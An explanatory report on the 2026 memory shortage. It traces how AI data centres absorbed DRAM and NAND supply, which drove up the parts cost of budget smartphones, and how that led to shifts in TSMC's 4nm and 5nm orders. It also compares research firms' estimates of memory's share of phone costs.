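# The AI memory shortage, smartphone costs and TSMC's 4nm and 5nm capacity in 2026

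## Memory chips, phone parts and chip factories

In May 2026, technology news sites linked AI's demand for memory to a shift in production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many of the world's processor designers. Saleem wrote in *AMD’s Lisa Su Quietly Cashes In On The Smartphone Industry’s Deep Freeze*, on Wccftech, that memory makers had given most of their capacity to the kind of memory AI processors use. By this account, ordinary memory ran short and came to 54% of the parts cost of an entry-level phone. Demand for cheaper phones stalled, and MediaTek and Qualcomm, which design phone processors, cut their production at TSMC by about 20,000 to 30,000 wafers. Saleem concluded from remarks by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, on an earnings call that AMD, which designs processors for servers and PCs, then took up the capacity they had left. KOCPC, in Taiwan, retold the account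 on 10 May in *Will the cold winter in the mobile phone industry turn into nutrients* (2026).

In order, the links are:

1. Memory supply. AI data centers absorb memory production, which leaves less for everyone else.
2. Phone parts cost. Phone makers pay more for the memory in each phone.
3. Phone sales. Phones get dearer or worse, and people buy fewer of them, above all at the cheap end.
4. Chip orders. MediaTek and Qualcomm need fewer processors and order fewer from TSMC.
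5. TSMC's lines. Room opens up on the production lines for 4nm and 5nm chips.
6. AMD. It uses that room to make more server processors.

Any of these steps could happen without the next one following. For example, phone sales could fall without Qualcomm changing its orders, and TSMC could free a production line without AMD using it.

### What the memory does

A phone's specifications usually list two amounts of memory, such as 8 GB and 256 GB. The smaller is DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. The larger is NAND flash memory, which keeps apps, photos and files even when the power is off. When someone opens an app, the phone copies the data it needs from NAND into DRAM, where the processor can access it quickly.

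DRAM is fast but loses its data when the power is off. *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) describes a DRAM cell as one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor holds a charge that represents a 0 or a 1, and the transistor controls access to it. Because the charge leaks, the memory has to read and rewrite its contents, about every 32 milliseconds in DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers. NAND keeps its data without power and stores it even more densely, but it moves data slowly and wears out after a limited number of rewrites. It therefore can't replace DRAM, and a phone needs both.

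LPDDR is low-power DRAM. Phone makers use it to save battery and solder it in place, so a buyer cannot add more later. AI servers increasingly use it too. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) lists LPDDR5, a recent generation, among the kinds of memory for which AI has raised demand.

HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a type of DRAM. Manufacturers stack up to 16 DRAM chips and place the stack right beside an AI processor, with many connections between the two, so that data can flow much faster than it could from memory elsewhere on the board. Stacking is difficult and spoils more chips, which Li and colleagues give as one reason HBM costs substantially more than standard DRAM. Because HBM's storage cells are DRAM cells, a memory maker can choose to put its DRAM capacity into HBM or into memory for phones. Conventional DRAM here means all DRAM other than HBM, whether for phones,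 PCs or servers.

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The Chinese maker CXMT came fourth with 9%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to figures from another research firm, Counterpoint, in 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). The two firms' figures for the three leaders agree to the nearest percentage point. Smaller makers such as Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond mostly sell older types of DRAM.

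HBM has fewer suppliers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, which is the whole market after rounding. CXMT sells LPDDR for phones but had only begun early, low-volume production of HBM by September.

NAND has more makers. Samsung led with 28% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix had 19%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026). The makers behind them include Micron, SanDisk, Japan's Kioxia and China's YMTC. YMTC ranked third by the amount of storage shipped but fifth by revenue, because it sells relatively little to server customers.

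### Companies with factories and companies without

Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and CXMT design their own memory, make it in their own factories and sell it under their own names. Each company can decide by itself to make more HBM and less phone memory.

MediaTek, Qualcomm and AMD design processors but have no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and all three mainly use TSMC. MediaTek and Qualcomm sell systems-on-chip (SoCs). An SoC is a phone's main processor and combines the computing cores, the graphics and usually the modem on one chip. Most Android phones use a MediaTek Dimensity or Qualcomm Snapdragon SoC. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* names both companies, with Apple, among the main phone and PC customers for TSMC's 3nm process. The relevant AMD products are its fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC server processors, Genoa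 and Turin.

TSMC has made chips for other companies since its founding in 1987. In its annual report for 2025, the company states that it designs and sells no chips under its own name, and that it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year. The same production line can make phone chips for one customer and server chips for another.

### Why TSMC cannot make the missing memory

DRAM and processors come out of different factories with different equipment, so memory production could not have pushed phone processors off TSMC's lines.

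A DRAM maker wants as many cells as possible on a chip, each with a capacitor that holds its charge, while a maker of processors (logic chips) wants transistors that switch fast and many layers of metal wiring to connect them. To save space, DRAM makers build the capacitors very tall and narrow, which Li and colleagues consider impractical to combine with high-performance logic. Varghese (2026), who works for the equipment maker Applied Materials, notes in *Advancing DRAM Performance With Logic-Class Technologies* that the high temperatures needed to form the capacitors can also harm transistor performance.

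Engineers who want to put computing circuits inside memory often face the limits of DRAM manufacturing. According to *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025), transistors made in a DRAM process have thicker insulating layers and longer channels than those made in a logic process, so they switch more slowly and waste more energy, and a DRAM chip has only a few layers of wiring. Engineers usually solve this by making two chips. In *Sangam* (2025), a design for an AI accelerator, the memory cells are on a chip made in a DRAM process, and the control and computing circuits are on another made in a logic process.

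Converting a whole factory is possible in principle, but it takes too long to help in a shortage. In March 2026 Micron (2026) completed its purchase of a plant in Tongluo, Taiwan, from PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. The plant already had about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, the filtered space in which chips are made, for standard-size wafers. The $1.8 billion price did not include production equipment, according to TrendForce's *Micron’s Acquisition of PSMC’s Tongluo Fab Could Lift Global DRAM Supply Outlook* (2026). Although Micron is an experienced DRAM maker and the building was already standing, it still had to refit the cleanroom and install its own tools. It expects meaningful shipments only from its fiscal year 2028, which begins around September 2027, about a year and a half after the purchase.

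Some companies work in both industries. Samsung has a foundry business as well as a memory business, and PSMC makes some older DRAM alongside its foundry work. The industries also share some techniques. Varghese describes DRAM makers adopting a transistor design that processors have used for more than a decade, and building the control circuits on a separate wafer that they then bond to the memory cells. These overlaps don't enable TSMC to make DRAM on a line for phone processors.

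TSMC works with memory in two ways. First, it makes some of the base chips that sit under HBM stacks, which are logic chips that handle communication with the processor. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025), citing the German outlet HardwareLUXX, reports that TSMC plans to use one of its 3nm processes for a coming custom version. Second, TSMC packages memory with other chips. One of its packaging services mounts HBM stacks beside AI processors, and another combines phone SoCs with DRAM. In both cases the DRAM comes from a memory maker. If anything, growing HBM production brings TSMC extra orders for base chips.

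The memory shortage affects TSMC's 4nm and 5nm lines indirectly. Expensive memory raises phone prices, so people buy fewer phones and phone makers need fewer processors. Analysts at SemiAnalysis call the smartphone industry a "release valve" for this reason. They were writing about TSMC's crowded 3nm lines, in a passage summarized in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Spare capacity on TSMC's lines doesn't relieve the memory shortage, because TSMC can only offer it to another customer with a logic chip to make or refit the line for a different logic process.

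### Wafers, dies and nodes

Chip factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 mm across in modern plants. A factory builds hundreds of copies of a chip on each wafer, then cuts them apart into pieces called dies. A wafer start is one wafer entering production, and the industry usually states a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month. At advanced nodes, a wafer spends months in the factory, so the supply of finished chips drops months after a customer reduces its wafer starts.

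The number of chips a wafer yields depends mainly on their size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for at most about 700 chips of 100 square millimeters, a plausible size for a phone processor. The real number is lower because the round edge wastes space and some chips are defective. For chips of 600 square millimeters, the maximum is a little under 120. Estimating chip output from a wafer count therefore requires assumptions about chip size and defects, and the same number of wafers can yield very different numbers of chips for different customers.

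A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Names such as 5nm, 4nm and 3nm once referred to a measurement on the chip but are now just labels. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. Chip designers move their best products to the newest node and often keep selling older products. By May 2026, for example, AMD had begun producing its next server processor, Venice, on TSMC's 2nm process, according to Newswav's *AMD ramping up Taiwan capacity as global CPU market tightens*. It was still selling its older Genoa and Turin processors.

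TSMC's 5nm and 4nm processes belong to the same generation, while 3nm is a separate one. TSMC describes its 4nm process, N4, as an enhanced version of its 5nm process, N5, with somewhat higher density. N4 and its variants use design rules compatible with N5's. These rules limit how narrow and close together a chip's features can be, so a customer can move a 5nm design to 4nm with little rework. Because N4 refines N5, wafers for both can run on largely the same equipment, and people in the industry tend to discuss 4nm and 5nm capacity together.

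The same production line can also make chips for both phones and servers. TSMC offers both nodes for smartphones and for what it calls high-performance computing, which includes PCs and servers, and KOCPC lists AMD's Genoa and Turin server chips as products of these nodes. AMD could therefore take over a phone chip's place in the queue, but not wafers already in production. Each design needs its own set of masks, the stencils that carry its pattern, so a wafer begun as a Snapdragon cannot be finished as an EPYC. AMD can also fill the place at short notice only with a chip it has already designed for that node, since a new design takes years.

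### Parts cost and the two prices of memory

The bill of materials, or BOM, is the total cost of the parts in a device, such as the screen, processor, memory, cameras, battery and case. It leaves out assembly, marketing, distribution and profit, so it is well below the retail price. Saleem gives memory's share of an entry-level phone's BOM, but in the next sentence calls it a share of the phone's "total cost", which is a much bigger claim.

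Memory's share of the BOM can also be a misleading guide to memory prices. In a hypothetical phone with $30 of memory and $70 of other parts, memory is 30% of the BOM. If the price of memory doubles, the BOM rises to $130 and memory's share rises to 46%, an increase of only about half. The share would also rise if the other parts got cheaper or the phone maker added more memory.

Memory has a contract price and a spot price. Large buyers negotiate the contract price with a memory maker, usually for a month or a quarter at a time. The spot price is for small lots delivered immediately, sold mostly through traders. Spot prices react within days to news or a rush of buying, and they often swing further than contract prices. A big phone maker gets most of its memory on contract, so a jump in the spot price may take a quarter or more to show up in its BOM, and may never show up in full. TechInsights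 reports that the largest buyers have been moving further away from the spot market by signing long-term supply agreements. Cloud companies' agreements with DRAM makers run for several years, and many of them cap the price.

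## How memory production moved to AI data centers

In 2022 and 2023 memory makers had far more supply than buyers wanted. People had bought PCs and phones early, during the pandemic, and bought fewer afterward, so memory prices collapsed. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut production to halt the fall, and SK hynix and Micron also cut spending on plants and equipment. Because memory plants take years to build, these spending cuts left the industry with less room to expand when the AI boom began.

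At first, the boom was mostly in HBM. Each AI processor carries several stacks of it, and by the third quarter of 2025 HBM brought in 40% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix Tops DRAM Market for Three Consecutive Quarters* (2025). Meanwhile, phone and PC memory was getting scarcer because makers were winding down DDR4 and LPDDR4, older generations that many cheap PCs and phones still use. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the first price rises, in the first half of 2025, to this wind-down.

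Conventional DRAM contract prices rose more in the fourth quarter of 2025 than TrendForce had forecast. It first predicted a rise of 8–13%, then raised this to 18–23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). Prices rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce initially forecast a rise of 55–60% and had raised this to 90–95% by 2 February (TrendForce, 2026).

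The increases have since become smaller. Samsung charged 50–60% more for LPDDR and other conventional DRAM in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Wccftech story cited in Sohail's *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027* (2026). Micron's average DRAM price rose by a little over 60% in its quarter from March to May, according to S&P Global (2026). TrendForce forecast increases of 13–18% for the third quarter in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and 10–15% for the fourth, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

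| Quarter | Conventional DRAM contract price, change on the quarter | Revenue from all DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | up 45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | up 90–95% (forecast) | about $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | up 50–60% (Samsung's prices) | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | up 13–18% (forecast) | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | up 10–15% (forecast) | quarter not over |

Multiplying the midpoints of the first four rows gives about a fivefold price increase in a year. The estimate is rough because it mixes forecasts with one company's prices, but the price of one common chip rose by a similar factor. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

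### What HBM costs in ordinary memory

SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of conventional DRAM. It expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving that year, and to grow again with the next generation. Stacking uses extra capacity because some chips are lost in the process and each chip needs room for the vertical connections through the stack.

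Suppose a memory maker runs 100 wafers a month, all of them conventional DRAM, each yielding one unit of bits. If it moves 10 wafers to HBM, it loses 10 units of conventional memory and gains 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 units, of HBM. The supply of conventional memory to phone and PC makers falls by 10%, and total bit output falls by 6.7%. At the HBM4 ratio of nearly four to one, the same 10 wafers yield about 2.5 units of HBM.

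SemiAnalysis gives an amount of memory equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand, which makes HBM about 9% of all DRAM bits. Because HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit, that 9% occupies about 22% of the wafers. If memory makers had used those wafers for conventional DRAM, they could have made nearly 30% more of it. This is only an estimate because it treats demand as output, but the effect is clearly large.

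Memory makers expanded HBM production mostly with new wafer capacity rather than by taking wafers away from phones. According to SemiAnalysis, total DRAM wafer capacity was still growing in March 2026, and HBM was absorbing most of the growth. That left little of the new capacity for conventional DRAM just as demand for it rose.

The phrase also suggests that HBM was more profitable than other memory, which was true until about the end of 2025. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, opened talks on its 2026 HBM supply in May 2025, when buyers still had the stronger bargaining position, and got prices well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Then the price of other memory rose sharply. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis put the margins on ordinary DDR memory close to or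 above those on contracted HBM. Around the middle of the year, TechInsights found HBM selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, although it cost about three times as much to make.

Memory makers had good reason to use additional wafers for ordinary memory in 2026. To earn the same revenue from a wafer, they had to sell HBM for three to four times as much per bit. The average DRAM price in the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, so HBM would have had to sell for about $5.70 to $7.60. TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). But makers still have contracts to fill and large customers to keep, and SemiAnalysis expected HBM buyers to have to pay more if they wanted extra wafers. If those buyers do pay more, conventional memory will become even scarcer.

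### Servers that need the same memory as phones

Most of the pressure on conventional DRAM supply in 2026 came from servers. It can't have come from HBM if HBM was the less profitable product. Cloud companies were moving from training AI models to running them for customers. According to TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq in February, this led them to build general-purpose servers as well as AI machines, and to order standard server memory modules in all sizes. Many servers were also due for replacement, according to SemiAnalysis.

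AI agents add to the demand for memory. They do much of their work, such as searching, running code and calling other software, on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use ordinary memory. Counterpoint found that AI data centers used to install about four AI processors (GPUs) for each CPU and now install about two, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each CPU also gets more memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, a CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes, up from 512 in the previous generation.

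That memory is LPDDR, the type phones use. One such CPU has as much of it as 192 phones with 8 GB each, and a full rack of 36 CPUs has as much as about 6,900 phones. Counterpoint named LPDDR5 in AI data centers as one of the drivers of DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*. Phone makers therefore lose supply indirectly, through wafers that go to HBM, and also have to bid for the same product against companies with much more money.

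TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while those companies were doubling their total spending. A maker of $150 phones has no comparable budget. Suppliers also put servers ahead of phones and PCs, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026).

Falling phone sales would probably not release enough memory to end the shortage. SemiAnalysis calculated that a 10% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to about 3% of DRAM demand, and a 25% cut about 7%. It expected shipments to drop 10–15% in 2026 and thought memory makers had already planned for this.

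### Flash storage goes to data centers

Shifting NAND flash from phones to data centers doesn't reduce total memory output the way shifting DRAM production to HBM does, because a flash chip holds about as many bits in a server drive as in a phone. It does leave less flash for phone makers.

Data centers use flash in enterprise SSDs, which are storage drives built for servers. AI operators use them to store training data, models and large searchable databases. In February, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for these drives would rise 53–58% in the first quarter of 2026, and NAND flash prices overall 55–60%. TrendForce estimated that the whole NAND market was short by only 4–5% in 2026 (Circuits Assembly, *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*), but even this small shortage raised prices sharply. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, NAND revenue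 rose about 400% while the number of bits sold rose 14%, so the price per bit more than quadrupled (Choi, 2026, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*).

Part of that increase comes from a change in what makers sell. SK hynix's average NAND price rose by a little over 20% in the third quarter, while the number of bits it sold hardly grew, because the company sold more enterprise drives, which cost more. SanDisk's market share rose by one percentage point measured in bits but fell by two measured in revenue. The average price is therefore a weaker guide to what a phone maker pays for storage than it seems.

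The DRAM boom also limits NAND supply. Most big NAND makers also make DRAM, and they gave scarce factory space to DRAM first, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027*. For NAND, they relied on newer processes that fit more bits on each wafer.

### Why supply responds slowly

Every memory maker would like to sell more now that prices have risen fivefold, but they lack cleanroom space. A company can order equipment for an existing cleanroom and have it running within about a year. When its cleanrooms are full, it has to build more, and even a finished building like Micron's in Tongluo takes about a year and a half to get running. Counterpoint expects the main new plants to start production only in 2028. Until then, extra output has to come mostly from processes that fit more memory on each wafer and from using the remaining space in existing plants.

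Some buyers suspect that memory makers caused the shortage deliberately, and Sohail mentions a US class action that accuses Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of collusion. The three companies invite suspicion because they hold about 90% of the market and are making record profits. But full cleanrooms and cautious investment after a slump would produce the same prices without any agreement among them, and the accusation remains unproven.

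Long-term agreements determine which buyers the shortage affects most. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) attributes the smaller price increases forecast for the third quarter partly to price caps in American cloud companies' contracts. TrendForce estimated that such caps covered about half of all DRAM purchases by the fourth quarter, as reported in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). The contracts also promise supply, so other buyers compete for what is left, and North American cloud companies kept ordering extra server memory even after signing.

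*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in September that the imbalance would get worse in 2027 as makers signed more of these agreements. A month later, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This makes more sense as a forecast of what smaller buyers without agreements will get. It can hardly describe total output, because TrendForce expected DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

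CXMT, which makes almost no HBM, is the main source of additional conventional DRAM. Its third-quarter revenue was more than seven times that of a year earlier, and its gross margin was 89.5%, 박 reported in November. With a margin that high, it isn't undercutting its competitors. Industry revenue from DDR and LPDDR rose five- or sixfold over the same year, so most of CXMT's growth also came from higher prices. Its share of DRAM revenue fell from 10% in the second quarter to 9% in the third. Chinese phone makers can buy from it freely, while Apple has had to lobby the US government for permission. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, thinks a deal with CXMT would make Apple's supply safer but not cheaper, according to Sohail.

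### War, trade restrictions and Stargate

The war in Iran did not start the memory shortage. The fighting began at the end of February 2026, almost four weeks after TrendForce published its forecast of a 90–95% price rise. Some people cite the war as a cause because Qatar, one of the largest producers of helium, ships it through the Strait of Hormuz, and chip factories use the gas to cool wafers and find leaks. The war may have made buyers more nervous that spring, but a serious lack of helium would have cut output at TSMC as well as at the memory makers, and DRAM shipments were still growing in the third quarter.

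Trade restrictions are a more plausible explanation, though they explain why supply can't catch up rather than why prices started rising. American export rules keep CXMT from buying the most advanced equipment. During 2025 Samsung and SK hynix also stopped selling their used machines to Chinese buyers because they feared Washington's reaction. Without these limits CXMT could probably have expanded faster, though it is hard to say by how much, and it would still have needed time to build.

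The claim that OpenAI uses 40% of the world's DRAM is very unlikely to be true of 2026, even counting server memory. By the estimate above, HBM for all the world's AI processors took a little over a fifth of DRAM wafers that year. The 40% figure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, its data center project. The plans were for up to 900,000 wafers a month, which press reports put at about 40% of world output. A letter of intent is not an order, and 900,000 was a maximum for some later date. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives in the autumn of 2026, neither side reported a supply deal, according to TechRadar.

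The letters may still have raised prices by changing buyers' expectations. They became public just as the fourth-quarter surge began, and purchasing managers who read that one company wanted 40% of all DRAM had good reason to order early. Nobody has separated this possible effect from that of the orders cloud companies were placing anyway.

### The TurboQuant dip

For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, some people thought software would solve the memory shortage. On 24 March Google publicized TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it processes a text. Google reported that the method shrank this data to a sixth of its size and made part of the computation run up to eight times as fast on Nvidia's H100 processors. Shares in Micron, SanDisk and other storage companies fell. Spot prices dipped, and memory kits for PCs became somewhat cheaper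 over the following months, though their prices stayed far above the old level.

TurboQuant compresses a model's working data to a sixth of its size, but not the model itself, which also has to sit in memory. If each takes up half the memory, the compression saves about 42% of the total, less than assumed by those who thought it would end the shortage. That would still be a large saving, but operators can use the freed memory to serve more customers or handle longer texts, and demand for both was growing quickly. TrendForce (2026) reported in May that heavy business users of AI agents were consuming up to four times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as before.

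The dip in the spot market barely affected the contract market. Micron's increase of over 60% covers March to May, the same months as the dip. DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter, and suppliers' inventories were at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Spot traders had reacted to a piece of news, while cloud companies kept negotiating for memory they needed.

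### The third quarter of 2026 and the forecasts

Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. TrendForce's figures show almost the same growth, from the $41.4 billion in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) to $192.6 billion. News reports usually add that shipments rose only about 4%, but that is growth over a single quarter, while the 369% is growth over a year, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Revenue rose 24.5% in that quarter, so the price per bit went up by about 20%. Price accounts for most of the growth over either period, but comparing a year's revenue growth with a quarter's shipment growth overstates its share.

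HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of the total fell because DDR revenue rose 500% and LPDDR revenue rose nearly 400%.

Neither TrendForce nor Counterpoint expects DRAM prices to fall in 2027. TrendForce expects them to keep rising, but more slowly, by 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Counterpoint expects them to stabilize around the middle of the year. TrendForce's central forecast puts the first general decline in conventional DRAM contract prices in the first quarter of 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if server purchases slow sharply, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

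The NAND shortage should ease much sooner. In July TrendForce expected supply to improve in the second half of 2027. By late November it expected contract prices to be flat or down by as much as 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and to fall from the second quarter on, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Chinese cloud companies had cut orders for both DRAM and NAND. North American companies bought most of the server DRAM this freed up, but not enough of the NAND drives.

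The AI demand behind these numbers is somewhat uncertain. TrendForce found buyers reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because US policy on data centers and Nvidia's financing help for smaller cloud companies might change, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). TrendForce cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, still over a quarter more than its May forecast.

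I would not lean hard on any of these dates.

TrendForce's forecasts were far off on the size of both big surges. On 6 November it said DRAM price rises would accelerate in early 2027, as TechRadar reported, but twelve days later it forecast smaller rises. In March the chairman of SK Group, SK hynix's parent, predicted a shortage until 2030, though his group sells memory and has reasons to predict one.

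Memory prices may also stay above their old level after they fall. Jeff Pu of GF Securities, a Chinese broker, expects DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and halve to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. In his best case for buyers, the price drops 75%, to $4. A gigabyte cost about $1.60 to $2.40 before the surge, according to Counterpoint's figures.

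## How memory reached 54% of an entry-level phone's cost

The 54% in the May 2026 story is the sum of Saleem's figures for DRAM (35% of an entry-level phone's bill of materials) and NAND (19%). Saleem gave both figures earlier that spring in *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines*, but named no source for either.

Both probably come from Counterpoint. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026), published in March, charts memory's share of parts cost through the second quarter of 2026, but its text gives a share for cheap phones only for the first quarter. In November, *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026) used the 54% figure and credited Counterpoint's March estimates in a caption.

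The split between DRAM and NAND also fits Counterpoint's model. Counterpoint forecast that in the second quarter, DRAM would make up 20% of the parts cost of a mid-range phone with 8 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage, and NAND 16%, or $1.25 of DRAM for every dollar of NAND. Its typical cheap phone has 6 GB and 128 GB, which is 1.5 times as much DRAM per gigabyte of storage. At the same prices per gigabyte, that phone would have about $1.88 of DRAM for every dollar of NAND, which splits the 54% into 35% for DRAM and 19% for NAND. The match may be partly luck, because the cheap phone uses older types of DRAM and NAND, which are priced separately. Still, no other research firm's public figures come as close.

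If Counterpoint is the source, the 54% figure was a forecast made in March for a quarter that had not started, and Wccftech then reported it as current fact.

It is also a model estimate, as are all the figures that follow. Phone makers don't publish what they pay, so research firms take phones apart, identify the parts and estimate a price for each. A large maker that still has memory it bought in 2025 may have paid much less than the estimate, and a small one buying from traders may have paid more.

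### Other estimates, from 43% to 65%

Counterpoint estimated that memory made up 43% of the parts cost of a phone with a wholesale price below $200 in the first quarter of 2026. Memory's share had been 20% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑* (황, 2026). Counterpoint's typical phone has 6 GB of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone DRAM, and 128 GB of eMMC, an older and slower type of flash storage. Counterpoint assumed that the cost of all other parts stayed the same.

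Omdia, another research firm, gives much higher figures for the same quarter. Its *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%* puts memory's share at nearly 60% for phones under $400 and over 64% for phones under $99. Rao (2026), in *Thanks, AI companies*, reports the exact figure for the first group from Omdia's chart as 59%, up from 32% in the third quarter of 2025. 9to5Google's *Android phones will reportedly see more downgrades, fewer cheap devices* applies the 59% to phones from $100 to $400, which would exclude the cheapest phones.

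The "up to 64%" in July headlines, such as that of Killian (2026), *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages*, is Omdia's figure for the cheapest phones. It covers January to March, a quarter earlier than the 54% reported in May, and a much cheaper group of phones, so the two figures don't show that memory's share rose ten points in two months. Killian's headline also mislabels the 64% as a share of "total cost", as Wccftech did.

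A third firm, IDC, gives the highest figure, putting memory at over 65% of parts cost at the low end of the market (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026*).

| Firm | Phones | Quarter | Memory's share of parts cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | wholesale price under $200, 6 GB + 128 GB | Q1 2026 | 43% |
| Probably Counterpoint, via Saleem | entry-level | Q2 2026 (forecast) | 54% |
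| Omdia | under $400 | Q1 2026 | 59% |
| Omdia | under $99 | Q1 2026 | over 64% |
| Popal and colleagues (IDC) | low end | Q2 2026 | over 65% |

The different quarters explain the gap between 43% and 54%, but not the gap between 43% and 59%, since both of those figures are for the first quarter. Price bands can't explain the second gap either, because Omdia's group includes phones that cost up to $400, and their better screens and cameras should make memory a smaller share of the total cost than in Counterpoint's group.

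Counterpoint's and Omdia's figures both show the cost of memory tripling over two quarters relative to a cheap phone's other parts, but the firms disagree about memory's share of the cost before the surge. In Counterpoint's phone, memory went from 20% to 43% of the cost, or from 25 cents to 75 cents per dollar of other parts. In Omdia's phones, it went from 32% to 59%, or from 47 cents to $1.44.

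Some of that disagreement may come from configuration, since many phones under $400 have more than 6 GB of DRAM and 128 GB of storage. But for Counterpoint's phone to start at Omdia's 32%, it would need nearly twice as much memory without any extra spending on other parts, which is unlikely. Much of the rest probably comes from method, because Omdia seems to average over the phones in a price band, while Counterpoint prices one typical configuration. The firms may also count different things as parts or use different memory prices, but their public summaries don't have enough detail to tell.

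IDC estimated that memory costs had risen nearly 300% in a year, or almost fourfold. If memory made up $65 of every $100 spent on parts after a fourfold rise, it cost about $16 before. With the other parts unchanged at $35, memory's starting share was about 32%, the same as Omdia's, though for a slightly earlier quarter.

### Two checks on Counterpoint's figures

Counterpoint's March estimates for its typical cheap phone imply that memory prices would rise 87% in the first quarter of 2026. It estimated that the phone's total parts cost would rise 25% that quarter, with memory ending at 43% of the total. If the parts cost $100 before, they would cost $125 afterward, with $53.75 going to memory and $71.25 to the other parts. Counterpoint held the cost of the other parts constant, so memory must have cost $28.75 at the end of 2025, about 29% of the total.

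That is a bit high. Counterpoint's price tracker had phone DRAM up by over 50% in the quarter and NAND by over 90%. A cheap phone's memory cost is mostly DRAM, so the combined cost should have risen by a little over 60%. Prices for older memory like LPDDR4X may have risen faster than the average. The 25% may also be slightly too high for this phone. Counterpoint's summary gives the rise as "over 20%", and a rise of exactly 20% would imply that memory went up 63%, which fits the tracker well.

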